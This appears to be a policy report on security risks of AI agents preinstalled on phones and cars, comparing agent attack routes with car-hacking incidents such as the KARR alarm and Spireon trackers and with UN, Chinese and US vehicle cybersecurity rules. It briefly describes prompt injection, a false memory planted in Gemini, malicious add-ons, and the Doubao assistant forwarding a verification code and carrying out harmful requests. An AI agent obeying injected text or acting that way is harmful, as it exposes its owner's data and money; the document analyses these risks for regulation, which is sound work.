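An attacker may be able to bypass the AI model by using the device's hardware or connections directly. A Bluetooth link or a debugging connection may accept commands from anyone who can reach it. The attacker can then do whatever that connection allows, which is a short list of commands on a car alarm and may be nearly everything on a phone.

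Radio attacks are limited because they usually require someone to be nearby. This limit matters less when every unit shares a key, as with the KARR alarm.

For phones, the evidence on this route comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested five agents. All five required the owner to leave on a debugging connection meant for developers, which created a permanent opening. With three of the agents, another app with no permissions could read sensitive text as the agent entered it, in all 20 trials. The test text included non-English characters, which two of those three agents handled through a less protected channel. An app with accessibility permission could read the text entered by any of the five.

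A built-in agent's protected channel doesn't help if the maker ships the phone with a debugging function switched on, because every unit then has the same weakness. The owner is unlikely to look for a function nobody mentioned. Before changing any settings on a new device, a reviewer can check whether debugging is active and whether any radio accepts commands from equipment the owner hasn't paired.

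### The provider's servers and accounts

Many agents do part of their work on a company's servers. An attacker who breaks into an owner's account gains that person's data and perhaps control of their devices, but one who breaks into the servers might reach every device that trusts them.

The false memory planted through the Gemini flaw belonged to the user's account, so replacing or resetting the phone probably wouldn't have removed it. The Doubao assistant has sent some screenshots of the owner's phone to a cloud server, and an attacker with access to that server could see them for as long as the company keeps them.

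There is much less evidence about break-ins at the agent companies themselves, partly because outside researchers can't lawfully attack a provider's live systems. Zhang and colleagues excluded attacks on the supply chain and on the model behind the agent from their study. The nearest precedent comes from cars, where researchers had hijacked a Jeep over the internet by 2015.

Preinstallation adds the maker's authority to what an attacker could exploit. An attacker who obtained the maker's system key and control of the update service could change the agent on every unit, and owners would see an ordinary over-the-air update. The provider's stop command, which halts a faulty agent everywhere, carries a smaller version of the same risk because an intruder could also send it.

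Nobody can patch devices without a channel like this, so the reviewer should ask who can use it, what the servers can tell the device to do, and how the device verifies that a command is genuine. The reviewer should also ask whether the owner can see which other devices are signed in to the account, and whether the owner can read and clear the agent's memory.

### Software planted before sale

This route has already affected phone owners. In October 2026 the security company Bitdefender reported malware, which it named Midnight Mimosa, preinstalled on cheap Android phones with MediaTek chips. The malware fakes clicks on advertisements and builds a proxy botnet, a network of hijacked devices that relays other people's internet traffic (Paganini, 2026, *Bitdefender finds preinstalled Android malware you can't uninstall, seen in 150 countries*). The relayed traffic appears to come from the phone's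 owner.

The number of countries indicates how widely the phones spread, but not how many were infected. The chip maker's name helps identify the phones, but it doesn't mean MediaTek is responsible, since several companies may handle a cheap phone's software before it reaches a shop.

Midnight Mimosa makes money from advertisements and relayed traffic, so its relevance to AI agents is an inference, though a simple one. Every attack in the July study began with a malicious app already on the phone. Planted malware meets that condition before the buyer opens the box, so avoiding suspicious downloads doesn't help. If the malware has system privileges, it may not need to deceive the agent, because it can do many of the things the agent can.

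Anyone who can plant malware could also alter the agent. An altered agent might be harder to spot than ordinary malware, because a genuine agent also reads the screen and contacts a server.

An agent that accepts add-ons can also pick up malicious software after the sale. Pirch and colleagues note that in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an agent that users install themselves. These were real attacks, but the number of add-ons doesn't show how many people fell victim to them.

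A reviewer can buy phones from ordinary shops and compare their package lists and signatures with a list the maker supplies. Repeating this with later batches is worthwhile, because a clean sample submitted for approval is weak evidence about the phones on sale a year later. Any mismatch needs an explanation. Even if everything matches, the phone may not be clean, because someone could have altered the software before the maker signed it.

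### An insider with legitimate access

An insider at the manufacturer, the agent's provider, a carrier or a dealer may already have a login that lets them read an owner's data or send commands to the device, so they wouldn't have to break in. They could do whatever that login allows, which for a dealer's remote immobiliser could include stopping a customer's car.

Researchers who test phone agents have focused on attacks by outsiders, so there is little direct evidence on how insiders might misuse them. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* reports that agents often keep only temporary records of what they did, or store them as plain text that malware can alter, which would make an insider hard to catch. The records may not show whether the owner, the agent or another app performed an action, so a purchase that an employee triggered could look like the owner's.

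Aura proposes an encrypted record, kept on the phone under the owner's control, that ties each action to an identified agent. This would help an owner dispute a transaction afterwards, but it wouldn't stop the employee from acting or cover what staff do with data on the provider's servers.

Preinstallation increases the number of people who might have access to an agent. Someone who downloads an app normally has to worry about only one developer's staff, but the buyer of a phone or car may be exposed to the staff of several companies and have heard of only one. If a car is resold, the first dealer's employees may still be able to send it commands.

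A reviewer should ask each company how many people can send commands to a device, whether one person can do it alone, who checks the log, and how quickly a login stops working when an employee leaves or the device is sold.

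## What the record of car incidents shows

Cars have accepted remote commands long enough for researchers to find two of these five routes open on real vehicles, sometimes on millions of them. The two routes are the radio in the device and the server that sends it commands. In most of these cases, the weak point belonged to a company other than the carmaker, such as an alarm supplier, tracking firm or contractor, that the driver may never have heard of.

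### The KARR alarm

In 2018, a team led by Nishant Bhaskar, a doctoral student at UC San Diego, was searching for card skimmers, which criminals hide in petrol pumps to steal payment details, when it picked up Bluetooth signals it couldn't identify. UC San Diego reports that the team eventually traced them to car alarms from two companies, Rockledge and Acrisure, the maker of KARR. Dealers had been fitting KARR for about a year by then, and the public learned of the flaw only in July 2026.

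The unit can unlock the doors, keep a parked car from starting, sound the horn and flash the lights. All the units share one key, which the university compares to giving a whole product line the password 1234 with no way to change it. The researchers first identified at least 1.4 million vulnerable cars, and further analysis raised the estimate to at least 2.2 million.

A stranger can't use the alarm to stop an engine that is already running, although the title of Ismail (2026), *Anyone in Bluetooth Range Can Unlock Cars, Kill Engines*, suggests otherwise. Unlocking the doors doesn't start the car either, but a thief who got in without breaking a window could then use the same tools as a locksmith. Ismail reports that the alarm's Bluetooth radio stays on for ten minutes after the driver turns the car off, so a car parked overnight is probably out of reach for most of the night. Public databases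 hold location records for cars with these alarms, so a stranger could also track a particular car. And a delivery firm whose vans won't start in the morning loses a day's work even if nobody steals anything.

A KARR spokesperson called the flaw "highly complex" and said it presented a low risk in real-world conditions, while one of the UC San Diego professors called it "probably the worst" car hacking threat to date. Finding the flaw was hard, but that work has to be done only once. The researchers showed a Wired reporter that, with the right software, they could easily interfere with an alarm that lacked the update. They haven't published the details, so drivers without the update are relying on nobody else working them out.

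The official record supports KARR on one point. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had recorded no exploitation of the flaw as of 6 August 2026, according to the public entry reproduced in Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-18411* (2026), though the flaw had been public for less than three weeks. CISA also judged that an attacker couldn't automate the attack, which makes sense if someone has to go near each car. The entry gives a severity score of 7.2 out of 10, which is rated high, and *CVE-2026-18411* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, adds a score of 8.1 under an older version of the same scale. These scores measure what an attacker can do to one vulnerable unit, not how many units there are, so a regulator who ranked flaws by score alone would give this flaw the same priority if KARR were in only 200 cars.

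KARR works with more than 3,000 dealers across the United States. Dealers install its alarm to protect cars on the lot. They no longer need it for that after the sale, but nobody is responsible for removing it. According to Ismail, a customer who declines the alarm may have to ask for its removal, and some dealers make that difficult.

Most of the vulnerable cars came from Honda, Toyota, Mazda, Ford and Jeep dealerships. Those carmakers didn't make the KARR alarm, so if a fleet buyer asked one of them for a list of a car's connected equipment, the list would probably omit it. The buyer has to ask the dealer, or for a used car, the dealer that first sold it. A "KARR" or "SWDS" sticker on the driver's window is a useful clue, but a previous owner may have peeled it off.

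The manufacturer released a fix 18 months after the researchers reported the flaw. Malwarebytes' *Millions of cars could be tracked and unlocked by a hidden security flaw* (2026) estimates that roughly a million unaware owners can't be reached.

### The other five alarms

KARR was one of six systems that Yu and colleagues tested for their paper at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. Dealers or owners add such systems to a car so that a phone can control it. The tests found critical flaws in KARR, CarLink and Rockledge, but not in DS4, EvoStart or Linkr.

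Rockledge's flaw is harder to exploit than KARR's because an attacker would have to be present while the driver was using the system. The researchers couldn't confirm their Rockledge findings with the company, which hadn't replied when the university announced the results. They estimate that tens of thousands of cars have vulnerable remote-start systems. Installers splice these products into some of a car's most sensitive wiring, including the door locks, the ignition and the CAN bus, which is the internal network that connects the engine, transmission and other main components.

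The three systems that held up may be the most useful result for someone writing rules. They did the same kind of job over the same kind of radio as the others, so a seller can't argue that a secure version is technically impossible. As a simple safeguard, the researchers also suggest requiring someone to press a button inside the car before a new phone can connect, which a stranger outside a locked car can't do.

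Six products are too few to show whether dealers choose worse equipment than owners do. The team tested the security of the Bluetooth link, so a product that passed could still have a weakness elsewhere, such as in the seller's servers.

Intermediaries had supplied vulnerable equipment before, including the insurers' plug-in monitors that UW CSE described in 2015. Consumerist's *Hackers Cut A Corvette's Brakes Wirelessly* (2015) reports that a French company made the vulnerable device and distributed it worldwide, and that Metromile, an American insurance start-up, used it to calculate what to charge customers. Trucking fleets also used such devices. Researchers cut a Corvette's brakes through one. Unlike many KARR owners, the driver had agreed to plug in the device, but agreeing to have mileage counted did not mean agreeing to a remote connection to the brakes.

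### Trackers and carmakers' servers

A thief who had KARR's key would still have to walk up to each car, but the flaws that a group of security researchers found in late 2022 could be exploited from any distance. Curry's *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* described them the following year.

The project began at the University of Maryland, where Curry and his friends experimented with an electric scooter company's app and set off the horns and headlights of every scooter on campus for 15 minutes. They then realised that nearly every car built in the previous five years could take similar commands through its telematics, and spent a few months looking for vulnerabilities.

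The biggest finding involved Spireon, which runs trackers for car dealers, fleets and individual customers. The group obtained administrator access to a company-wide control panel, which would have let an attacker unlock cars, start their engines, disable their starters and read their locations. Spireon's customers included police and ambulance services in several large cities, and an attacker could have kept their vehicles from starting. The panel also allowed changes to the trackers' software, which could have given an attacker permanent access.

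Curry estimates that the panel could reach 15.5 million vehicles. That is the number of devices on Spireon's system, most of them in vehicles, and the group didn't take control of anywhere near that many. KARR's 2.2 million is also a count of exposed cars, but a thief could at most target the cars in one car park, one after another. Someone at Spireon's control panel might have disabled a whole city's ambulances from another country.

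The carmakers' own services had serious flaws too. An attacker who knew the identification number of a Kia, Honda, Nissan, Infiniti or Acura could lock or unlock the car, start or stop its engine and locate it. For a Hyundai or Genesis, the owner's email address was enough. The attacker could also lock owners out of the remote functions or transfer the car to someone else's account, and on a Kia could watch live images from the car's cameras. Carmakers advertise these functions, but an owner who never opened the app could still have been exposed.

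Some of the flaws could have harmed customers without any command to the car. Reviver manages digital number plates, and an intruder could have marked any customer's vehicle as stolen, which changes the plate and informs the authorities. The driver might then have had to explain the false report to the police. At Toyota's finance company, an intruder could have read customers' loan status.

A flaw in BMW's staff login system would have let the group into any employee's applications, including the ones dealers use. The group stopped testing there and reported the flaw, which BMW and Rolls-Royce have since fixed. Mercedes-Benz was slower to take the group's report seriously. The group had reached internal tools and documentation about how software connects to customers' cars, but the security team seemed to misunderstand the impact and asked for a further demonstration. A reviewer can ask a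 supplier in advance who reads outside security reports and how quickly someone with authority sees them.

A company can at least fix a flaw on its own server in one place. Subaru fixed such flaws within 24 hours, according to Malwarebytes.

### A dealers' platform and a contractor's website

Attackers can get into cars through dealers' software even when the dealer has installed nothing in them. SecurityWeek's *Flaws in Major Automaker's Dealership Systems Allowed Car Hacking, Personal Data Theft* reports research that Eaton Zveare, of the software company Harness, presented at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2025. He examined a platform that more than 1,000 US dealerships used to order cars, make sales and manage customers. Dealership staff needed an invitation to register, but Zveare created an account with national administrator rights.

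With a friend's permission, he used the platform to transfer the friend's car to a new account. He could then track the car, unlock it and start the engine from the carmaker's ordinary phone app. He believes the same steps would have worked on any of the company's models since 2012 with a standard telematics module, and that an attacker needed to know only the owner's name. Other portals for the same brand exposed contracts, financial documents and loan-car tracking.

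The weakness here was in the company's record of who owned the car. The app and the car both worked as designed, so a security test of the vehicle alone would have missed it.

The carmaker fixed the flaws after Zveare reported them, but nobody has published its name. The researchers' side argued that naming one company would distract from a problem across the industry. Withholding the name may encourage carmakers to cooperate, but it prevents fleet managers from checking whether their cars were exposed and regulators from counting the vehicles. The flaws involved more than 1,000 dealerships and 13 model years, which suggests a large number of vehicles, but the report gives no figure.

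The case with the most alarming potential effects has the least public evidence. In 2025 the security company Kaspersky presented an audit of one manufacturer's connected cars. According to Highways News' *Kaspersky uncovers vehicle telematics flaws that could let hackers take control*, Kaspersky's researchers got into the telematics system through a contractor's website. From there, an attacker could potentially have shifted gears or switched off the engine while someone was driving. The weaknesses in the audit were all ordinary ones. The manufacturer or its contractors had weak password rules, no two-factor authentication and too little separation between networks.

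The article is a short, second-hand account of work by a company that sells security services. It doesn't name the manufacturer, say how many vehicles were affected or mention a repair. "Potentially" could mean anything from a command sent to a moving test car to a conclusion drawn from documents. A regulator could reasonably use the case to ask every manufacturer which contractors' systems connect to its telematics, but not to claim that strangers can change gear in other people's cars.

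### The cases side by side

| Case | Who put the equipment in the car | Route | What an attacker could do | Vehicles | Known real-world harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KARR, 2026 | Dealers | Bluetooth, about five yards | Unlock doors, keep a parked car from starting | 1.4 million identified, at least 2.2 million estimated | None. CISA recorded no exploitation by 6 August 2026 |
| CarLink and Rockledge, 2026 | Dealers or owners | Bluetooth | Control vehicle functions, including remote starting on some cars | Tens of thousands with vulnerable remote-start systems, no figure for Rockledge | None reported |
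| Plug-in monitors, 2015 | Drivers, at an insurer's request, and trucking fleets | The device's wireless connection | Cut a Corvette's brakes | No figure | None reported |
| Spireon, 2022 | Dealers, fleets and individual customers | The tracking company's servers | Unlock, start, track, disable the starter, change the tracker's software | An estimated 15.5 million | None reported |
| Kia, Honda, Hyundai and other brands, 2022 | Carmakers | Carmakers' servers and customer accounts | Unlock, start, stop and track cars, transfer ownership | No figure | None reported |
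| Dealership platform, 2025 | An unnamed carmaker | The platform its dealers use | Track, unlock, start | No figure. Models since 2012 with standard telematics | None reported |
| Kaspersky audit, 2025 | An unnamed carmaker | A contractor's website, then the telematics system | Possibly shift gears or stop the engine during driving | No figure | None reported |

The vehicle counts can't be added together because the same car may appear in two rows. For example, a Honda with a KARR alarm was exposed both to someone standing beside it and, in 2022, to someone who had only its identification number. The KARR row would also have been blank in 2024, even though most of the alarms were already installed.

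### What the record leaves out

Every row in the table comes from people who looked for a flaw and reported it, so the last column is almost certain to be empty. Researchers show what is possible on a few cars, usually their own or a friend's, but their tests don't show how often criminals do the same thing.

Thieves use electronic methods. Scientific American's *Car Thieves Can Hack into Today's Computerized Vehicles* describes how they learned to defeat remote key fobs, which carmakers then had to redesign. But a car opened by radio has no broken glass, and its owner may report it missing or assume that somebody forgot to lock it. If thieves had used the KARR flaw before July 2026, probably nobody would have noticed. KARR's clean record is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

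Lists of known flaws also have gaps. *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) reports on a study by Srijita Basu and colleagues at two Swedish universities, who analysed 413 automotive software flaws from public records between January 2022 and September 2024. Applications outside the car, such as phone apps and web services, accounted for the largest share, at 36.2%. Chip systems and embedded software made up 23.5%, and telematics 14.8%. The share involving external software had grown since 2010–2019, even when the team used the method of the earlier study covering those years.

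KARR could not have been among the 413 because its public entry dates from August 2026, although dealers had been fitting it since 2017. Flaws in a company's own servers often get no public entry, and Curry's summary of findings lists no entries. The large share that Basu gives for external software may therefore still be too low.

Basu's team found only 17 automotive flaws from the period in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. That is a minimum, because CISA lists a flaw only after somebody detects its use. Most of the 413 appeared in none of the exploitation sources the team checked. Basu also cautions that the findings don't mean outsiders can exploit every flaw remotely or reach the driving controls, and that the data can't establish what share of cars someone could hack.

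The record also depends on which brands researchers choose to examine. Curry's group examined Mercedes-Benz because one of its members had bought one. A brand missing from Curry's list may have had better security, or it may just be that nobody in the group owned one of its cars. A buyer who compares suppliers by counting their published flaws would tend to penalise the ones that researchers have examined most closely.

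Cars that companies or their employees stopped on purpose are missing too, since that takes a working login and no flaw.

The record is good evidence of which designs fail. Using one key for every unit, for example, is a bad design whether or not a thief has exploited it. But the record is poor evidence of how often criminals exploit such flaws, so nobody can use it to estimate the chance that a given car will be attacked this year, and a rule shouldn't depend on such an estimate.

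### What carries over to AI agents

The car incidents involving hidden equipment apply most directly to preinstalled agents. With both the KARR alarm and the Showcase app on Pixel phones, an intermediary wanted a tool for its own purposes, the tool stayed on the product after the sale, and the customer wasn't told. A carrier that pays to have an agent preinstalled and later ends the contract has little reason to pay again for its removal. Agents are easier to remove than car equipment, though. Taking out a KARR unit means rewiring the car, while a phone maker can delete an agent from millions of phones with one update, so the maker has less excuse than a car dealer for leaving an unwanted agent in place.

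The risk of shared keys also applies to phones, but a phone maker's signing key is safer than KARR's shared secret. The phone stores only the public key, which checks signatures, so taking the phone apart won't reveal the private key that makes them. A reviewer should ask whether anything stored on one device would unlock another, though for the signing key the answer should be no.

Phones with the same agent share a different weakness, the AI model, so text that misleads it on one phone will probably mislead it on the others. A maker can replace a leaked key, and three of the six alarm systems show that a sound Bluetooth design is possible, but prompt injection has no equivalent remedy yet. A rule can therefore require alarm makers to prevent this kind of takeover, while a rule for agents has to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what a successful attack can do.

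The evidence about third-party servers is indirect, but it applies well to AI agents. Agent providers also have control panels, staff logins, customer accounts and contractors, and none of the server flaws above depended on anything specific to cars. An intruder who reached an agent's stored screenshots would learn much more than a car's location. Without a public audit of an agent provider comparable to Curry's work on cars, buyers have no good reason to assume that AI companies manage their logins better than BMW or Spireon did.

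The comparison is weakest on what happens after an attacker gets in. A KARR alarm accepts only a handful of commands. A tester can try them all in an afternoon and write down the worst result of each, and a regulator can ban the one that stops the car from starting. Nobody can do this for an agent. If an agent has five sensible actions available at each step, a ten-step task allows nearly ten million sequences, and a real phone offers far more than five actions.

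Unlike a car alarm's unlock command, the same action by an agent can also be harmless or harmful depending on the content. Forwarding a message would look harmless on a list of functions, but in the Tsinghua tests of the Doubao assistant it gave away a verification code.

That failure also needed no attacker. KARR was dangerous because a stranger could send a command that the alarm would carry out correctly. An agent can misread an ordinary request from its owner, or carry out a harmful request it should have refused, as the Doubao assistant did in some of the same tests. Closing every route outsiders could use would solve most of KARR's problem but only part of an agent's.

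Attacks on agents are also harder to detect. A driver whose car won't start knows within seconds that something is wrong. The false name that Yair planted in Gemini's memory would have caused no visible fault, and a message the agent sent would look like one from the owner. Few car incidents are known to have caused harm, and the lack of reported harm from phone agents in their first months on sale should reassure buyers even less.

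*Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) lists 297 flaws in equipment inside the car, 70% of them in the infotainment system, the screen and software for navigation, music and apps. The study attributes this to the system's complexity and the amount of outside data it handles. Voice assistants such as Volkswagen's work through the same system. In 2015, researchers reached a Jeep's driving functions through its infotainment system, which led Fiat Chrysler to recall about 1.4 million vehicles.

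Basu recommends separating the driving systems from entertainment and externally connected components, so that a breach in one doesn't automatically reach the other. For an in-car agent, this separation matters more than the quality of the AI model because it still holds when the model makes a mistake. A fleet buyer should ask the carmaker which components the agent can send commands to, and what physically or electronically prevents it from reaching the rest.

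## What vehicle cybersecurity rules require and whom they miss

The cybersecurity rules for vehicle type approval are the closest working model for regulating preinstalled agents. But they put almost every duty on the vehicle manufacturer, while the KARR alarm, the Spireon trackers and the insurers' plug-in monitors all came from other companies.

### Regulation 155 and the carmaker's security system

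Governments agree on shared vehicle standards through the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Two of its regulations, both in force since January 2021, deal with digital security. Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity. Its current text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), applies to cars, vans, lorries, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit, a small computer that runs some of the vehicle's functions.

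The carmaker has to pass two checks. First, the company needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes and responsibilities by which it finds and reduces hacking risks. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can recheck the company at any time and withdraw the certificate. Second, the authority checks each vehicle type by reading the maker's documents and testing a vehicle, concentrating on the risks the maker rated as high. A maker that loses its certificate may also lose its type approvals.

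For each vehicle type, the maker must carry out an exhaustive risk assessment that considers how the vehicle's parts interact with each other and with outside systems. An annex lists threats that every assessment must cover, including staff who abuse their access, intruders on the company's servers, interference with short-range radio, third-party software such as entertainment apps, and parts built to enable an attack. It also names plug-in devices in the diagnostic port and the manipulation of remote keys and immobilisers. The list therefore covers four of the five routes into a preinstalled agent but omits prompt injection, for which the nearest entry is a general one about accepting information from an untrusted source. Makers must also consider any other relevant risk, so the omission doesn't excuse them from assessing prompt injection, but an authority that works down the list could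 easily overlook it.

The carmaker must show how it manages its dependence on contracted suppliers and service providers. If a contractor's website gives outsiders a way into the telematics system, as in Kaspersky's audit, the carmaker can't avoid responsibility by saying the website belonged to another company. The word "contracted" limits this duty to companies the carmaker has an agreement with.

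The duties continue after the sale. The maker must monitor vehicles already on the road, and its management system must cover a "post-production phase" that ends only when no vehicle of the type is still in use. At least once a year, the maker must report new attacks to the authority and confirm that its protections still work. The authority can withdraw the certificate if it finds the maker's reports or response inadequate.

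The regulation is weaker on how fast a maker must act. It requires makers to deal with serious flaws within a "reasonable timeframe" but sets no number of days. Companies can interpret such wording loosely. Ismail quotes a KARR spokesperson as claiming that the company had responded "promptly", 18 months after the researchers' report.

It is also somewhat doubtful how far regulators can enforce duties that continue after production ends. In May 2026 a UN working party received a request for guidance on the legal basis of such duties, with Regulation 155 as one example, and on which authority they concern, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. A regulator's main threat is to withdraw type approval, which matters much less to a company once it stops selling the model.

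Finally, some cars have a dedicated environment for running other companies' software, such as an app store. The maker must secure that environment, and the authority must refuse approval if the maker hasn't. This requirement would cover an AI assistant that a driver downloads into the car's own system, but not a box that a dealer wires in under the dashboard.

### Regulation 156 and what drivers learn about updates

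UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires a similar management system for software updates. It covers road and farm vehicles that permit such updates, according to Glama's copy, *UN Regulation No. 156*. According to a presentation by Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis, the maker must record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether it affects anything the type approval covered, and confirmation that the maker tested it adequately.

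For over-the-air updates, the vehicle must also have enough power to finish the update and be able to return to the previous version if the update fails. The user must be able to learn beforehand what the update is for and how it will change the vehicle's functions.

Regulation 156 gives drivers a right to information but no right to refuse. A carmaker that tells drivers their voice assistant will soon be able to set the navigation doesn't have to ask whether they want that.

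The regulation is also changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) describes a September 2025 proposal that would make each certificate state which series of amendments it follows, because the newer "01 series" may require a maker to change its management system. A buyer who relies on a carmaker's certificate should therefore ask which series it covers. Another proposal would update the official guidance on interpreting the regulation, including how to notify users, but GlobalAutoRegs describes that guidance as non-mandatory.

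### Where the UN rules apply

The EU applied both regulations to new vehicle types from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from July 2024. Japan began phasing them in during 2022. Great Britain did not require Regulation 155 approval for new types until 1 June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car-security company VicOne. Thales' *Driving cybersecurity* counts 54 members of the 1958 agreement behind these regulations, including South Korea. The regulations apply in fewer countries than that, because each member chooses which UN regulations to apply.

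Older cars are mostly outside the rules. A car sold in 2019 needed no cybersecurity approval. For types approved before July 2024, a maker that could show it hadn't been possible to develop the type under a certified management system only had to show that it had adequately considered cybersecurity. A fleet buyer choosing used European cars shouldn't assume that they meet the full standard.

Official summaries can also lag behind the UN text, which now covers ordinary motorcycles and scooters. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK approval authority, last updated its page *Cyber Security and Software Updating* in May 2026, but the only lighter vehicles listed there are quads with a high level of automated driving.

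### China's standards and the driver's confirmation

China has its own mandatory standards for vehicle cybersecurity (GB 44495) and software updates (GB 44496). They took effect on 1 January 2026 and apply to carmakers that want to sell there, according to SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity, Software Updates, and Automated Driving Data*.

Like Regulation 155, GB 44495 requires a management system. The table of contents in Code of China's *GB 44495-2024 Technical requirements for vehicle cybersecurity* (2024) also lists chapters on technical requirements and test methods. UNECE largely leaves the choice of tests to national authorities, which must share their methods with each other. Writing the tests into the standard makes results easier to compare between companies, but the tests can become outdated.

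The update standard goes further than the UN's on consent. State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB 44496-2024* (2024) requires the vehicle to inform the user about an over-the-air update and obtain the user's confirmation before carrying it out. Inspectors check this by recording which options the car offers and what each one does. During the update, people must still be able to unlock the doors from inside. If the update fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. Carmakers should work from the edition now on sale, which incorporates a 2026 amendment.

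Under the confirmation requirement, a driver who keeps refusing updates also misses security fixes. The requirement applies only at installation. If one update both fixes the brakes and gives the assistant new powers, the driver can only accept or refuse both.

Another part of the standard may be more useful for agents. Before releasing an update, the maker must assess whether it adds or enables functions that did not exist when the authority approved the vehicle. This assessment is meant to catch changes like Tesla's update that let Grok set navigation destinations. The maker must also keep the software's version or identification number readable through a standard interface, so an inspector with ordinary tools can check what a car is running.

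China's government is tightening control over updates in other ways. In February 2025 two government bodies issued a joint notice on approvals, recalls and over-the-air updates for cars with driver-assistance systems, according to the law firm CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*.

### The United States: advice, recalls and a ban by origin

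The US has no equivalent of type approval. Manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, none of which covers cybersecurity. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety agency, has instead published voluntary best practices. The 2022 edition advises carmakers to consider the risks of aftermarket devices and the makers of those devices to build in strong protection. This guidance addresses the right companies, but they face no penalty for ignoring it.

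NHTSA's real power is over defects. According to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, the agency manages recalls of vehicle equipment as well as vehicles, so a recall can involve a company that doesn't make vehicles. A recall requires an unreasonable safety risk or a breach of a federal standard. The manufacturer must then repair, replace or refund the product without charge. RecallCheck's *Vehicle Safety Recalls* explains that the repair duty lasts at least 15 years from the first sale, whoever owns the vehicle. This gives second-hand buyers more certainty than a "reasonable timeframe".

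A recall can cover a hacking flaw. After the 2015 Jeep research, the cars' mobile network blocked the long-distance route of attack. IC3's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a notice from the FBI's internet crime centre, explains that the recall was still necessary because attackers could use other flaws at short range. The manufacturer planned to post owners a USB drive with the new software.

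The third element is a Commerce Department rule from January 2025. It bars carmakers and importers from using certain connectivity and automated-driving software from companies with links to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027, and certain connectivity hardware starting with model year 2030. The concern is that a foreign government could use the equipment to spy on drivers or interfere with cars. The rule restricts equipment by origin and sets no standard for how well the permitted equipment resists attack, although an alarm with one shared key is equally easy to abuse wherever it is made.

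### One flawed alarm under each set of rules

The table shows who would have a duty to act under each set of rules if a dealer installed a KARR-type alarm in a car after it left the factory and the alarm turned out to have a serious flaw.

| Rules | Carmaker | Dealer | Alarm maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Must protect the car's own systems and watch for attacks on the model, but need not repair the alarm | No duty | No duty, unless the carmaker contracted it |
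| UN Regulation 156 | No duty, because the alarm's software isn't the carmaker's update | No duty | No duty |
| GB 44495 and GB 44496 | Duties for its own vehicles and updates | No duty | No duty |
| NHTSA guidance | Advice only | No duty | Advice only |
| US recall law | Duty only for defects in its own products | Must complete an open recall before delivering a new car | Must provide a remedy if the flaw counts as a safety defect |
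| US Commerce Department rule | Must avoid banned connectivity suppliers | No duty to fix the flaw | No duty to fix the flaw |

Regulation 155 comes closest to covering the alarm through the monitoring it requires of carmakers. A carmaker that learned thieves were opening its cars through a dealer's alarm would probably have to mention it in its yearly report. It could also make its wiring harder to splice into. But it couldn't repair the alarm, because the fix comes from the alarm's maker and the owner has to install it through the KARR app. The regulation doesn't displace other laws on replacement parts, so EU rules on connected products or immobilisers might still apply to the alarm maker.

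US recall law is the only regime in the table that could have imposed a duty on KARR's maker, Acrisure. Yu and colleagues reported the flaw to NHTSA, but by early December 2026 there was no public sign that the agency had opened an investigation or ordered a recall. The known federal response was an advisory from CISA, the cybersecurity agency, and an advisory does not oblige anyone to fix a flaw. The advisory, which the Czech website Viry.cz lists, covers two Acrisure products, the KARR BT and the DR-100, with software from before 20 July 2026.

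NHTSA would first have to decide whether the flaw is a safety defect or only a theft risk. In 2023, several state attorneys general wanted a recall of Hyundai and Kia cars that thieves were starting without keys, but NHTSA declined because it had not found a safety defect. KARR's flaw looks more like a theft problem than the Jeep flaw did because it can't stop a moving car. But a stranger could leave a driver stranded by keeping a parked car from starting, which a regulator could reasonably call a safety matter.

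Under a recall, Acrisure would have to notify owners rather than rely on them to notice a window sticker. Dealers would also have to complete the recall work before delivering a new vehicle, and could face a penalty of up to $27,168 if they didn't, according to a recall notice to dealers on file with NHTSA (2026). That duty would cover cars still on the lot, but not the millions already sold.

If Regulation 155 had been in force for the cars in the incident record's seven cases, it would have covered the flaws in carmakers' servers, the dealership platform and the contractor's website, because all three were part of a carmaker's own systems or supply chain. It would have missed KARR, the two other vulnerable alarms, the insurers' monitors and Spireon's trackers. Spireon and KARR have the two largest exposure counts in the record, but nobody published a count for the carmakers' flaws, which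 may have exposed just as many cars.

### What a rule for preinstalled agents could copy

The most useful part of Regulation 155 is that it holds one named company responsible. After the Doubao dispute, outsiders could not tell whether ZTE or ByteDance would pay for a loss the agent caused. Under a similar rule, ZTE would need approval to sell the phone and would have to show the authority how it manages ByteDance as a supplier. The two companies could still divide the cost, but a customer or regulator would know whom to go to first. Under such a rule, Google couldn't have blamed Verizon or Smith Micro for the Showcase app either, because Google shipped it.

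An agent rule should also adopt the principle that duties last as long as people use the product. Phones change hands as cars do, and an agent with system privileges can still do harm after the phone model goes off sale. Because carmakers' duties after production remain an open question, it seems better to write this duty into the law itself, with a fine for violations, than to rely on a certificate the company may no longer need.

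Regulators could borrow from China the assessment of whether an update adds functions and the readable version number. Both would make a dated inventory much easier to keep. Regulators could also borrow the requirement to confirm updates, provided that security fixes and new powers are offered as separate choices.

### Equipment that sellers install

Rules for preinstalled agents that copied Regulation 155 unchanged would have the same gap. A phone maker would be responsible for the agent in its system image, but not for one that a shop or carrier added afterwards under its own contract.

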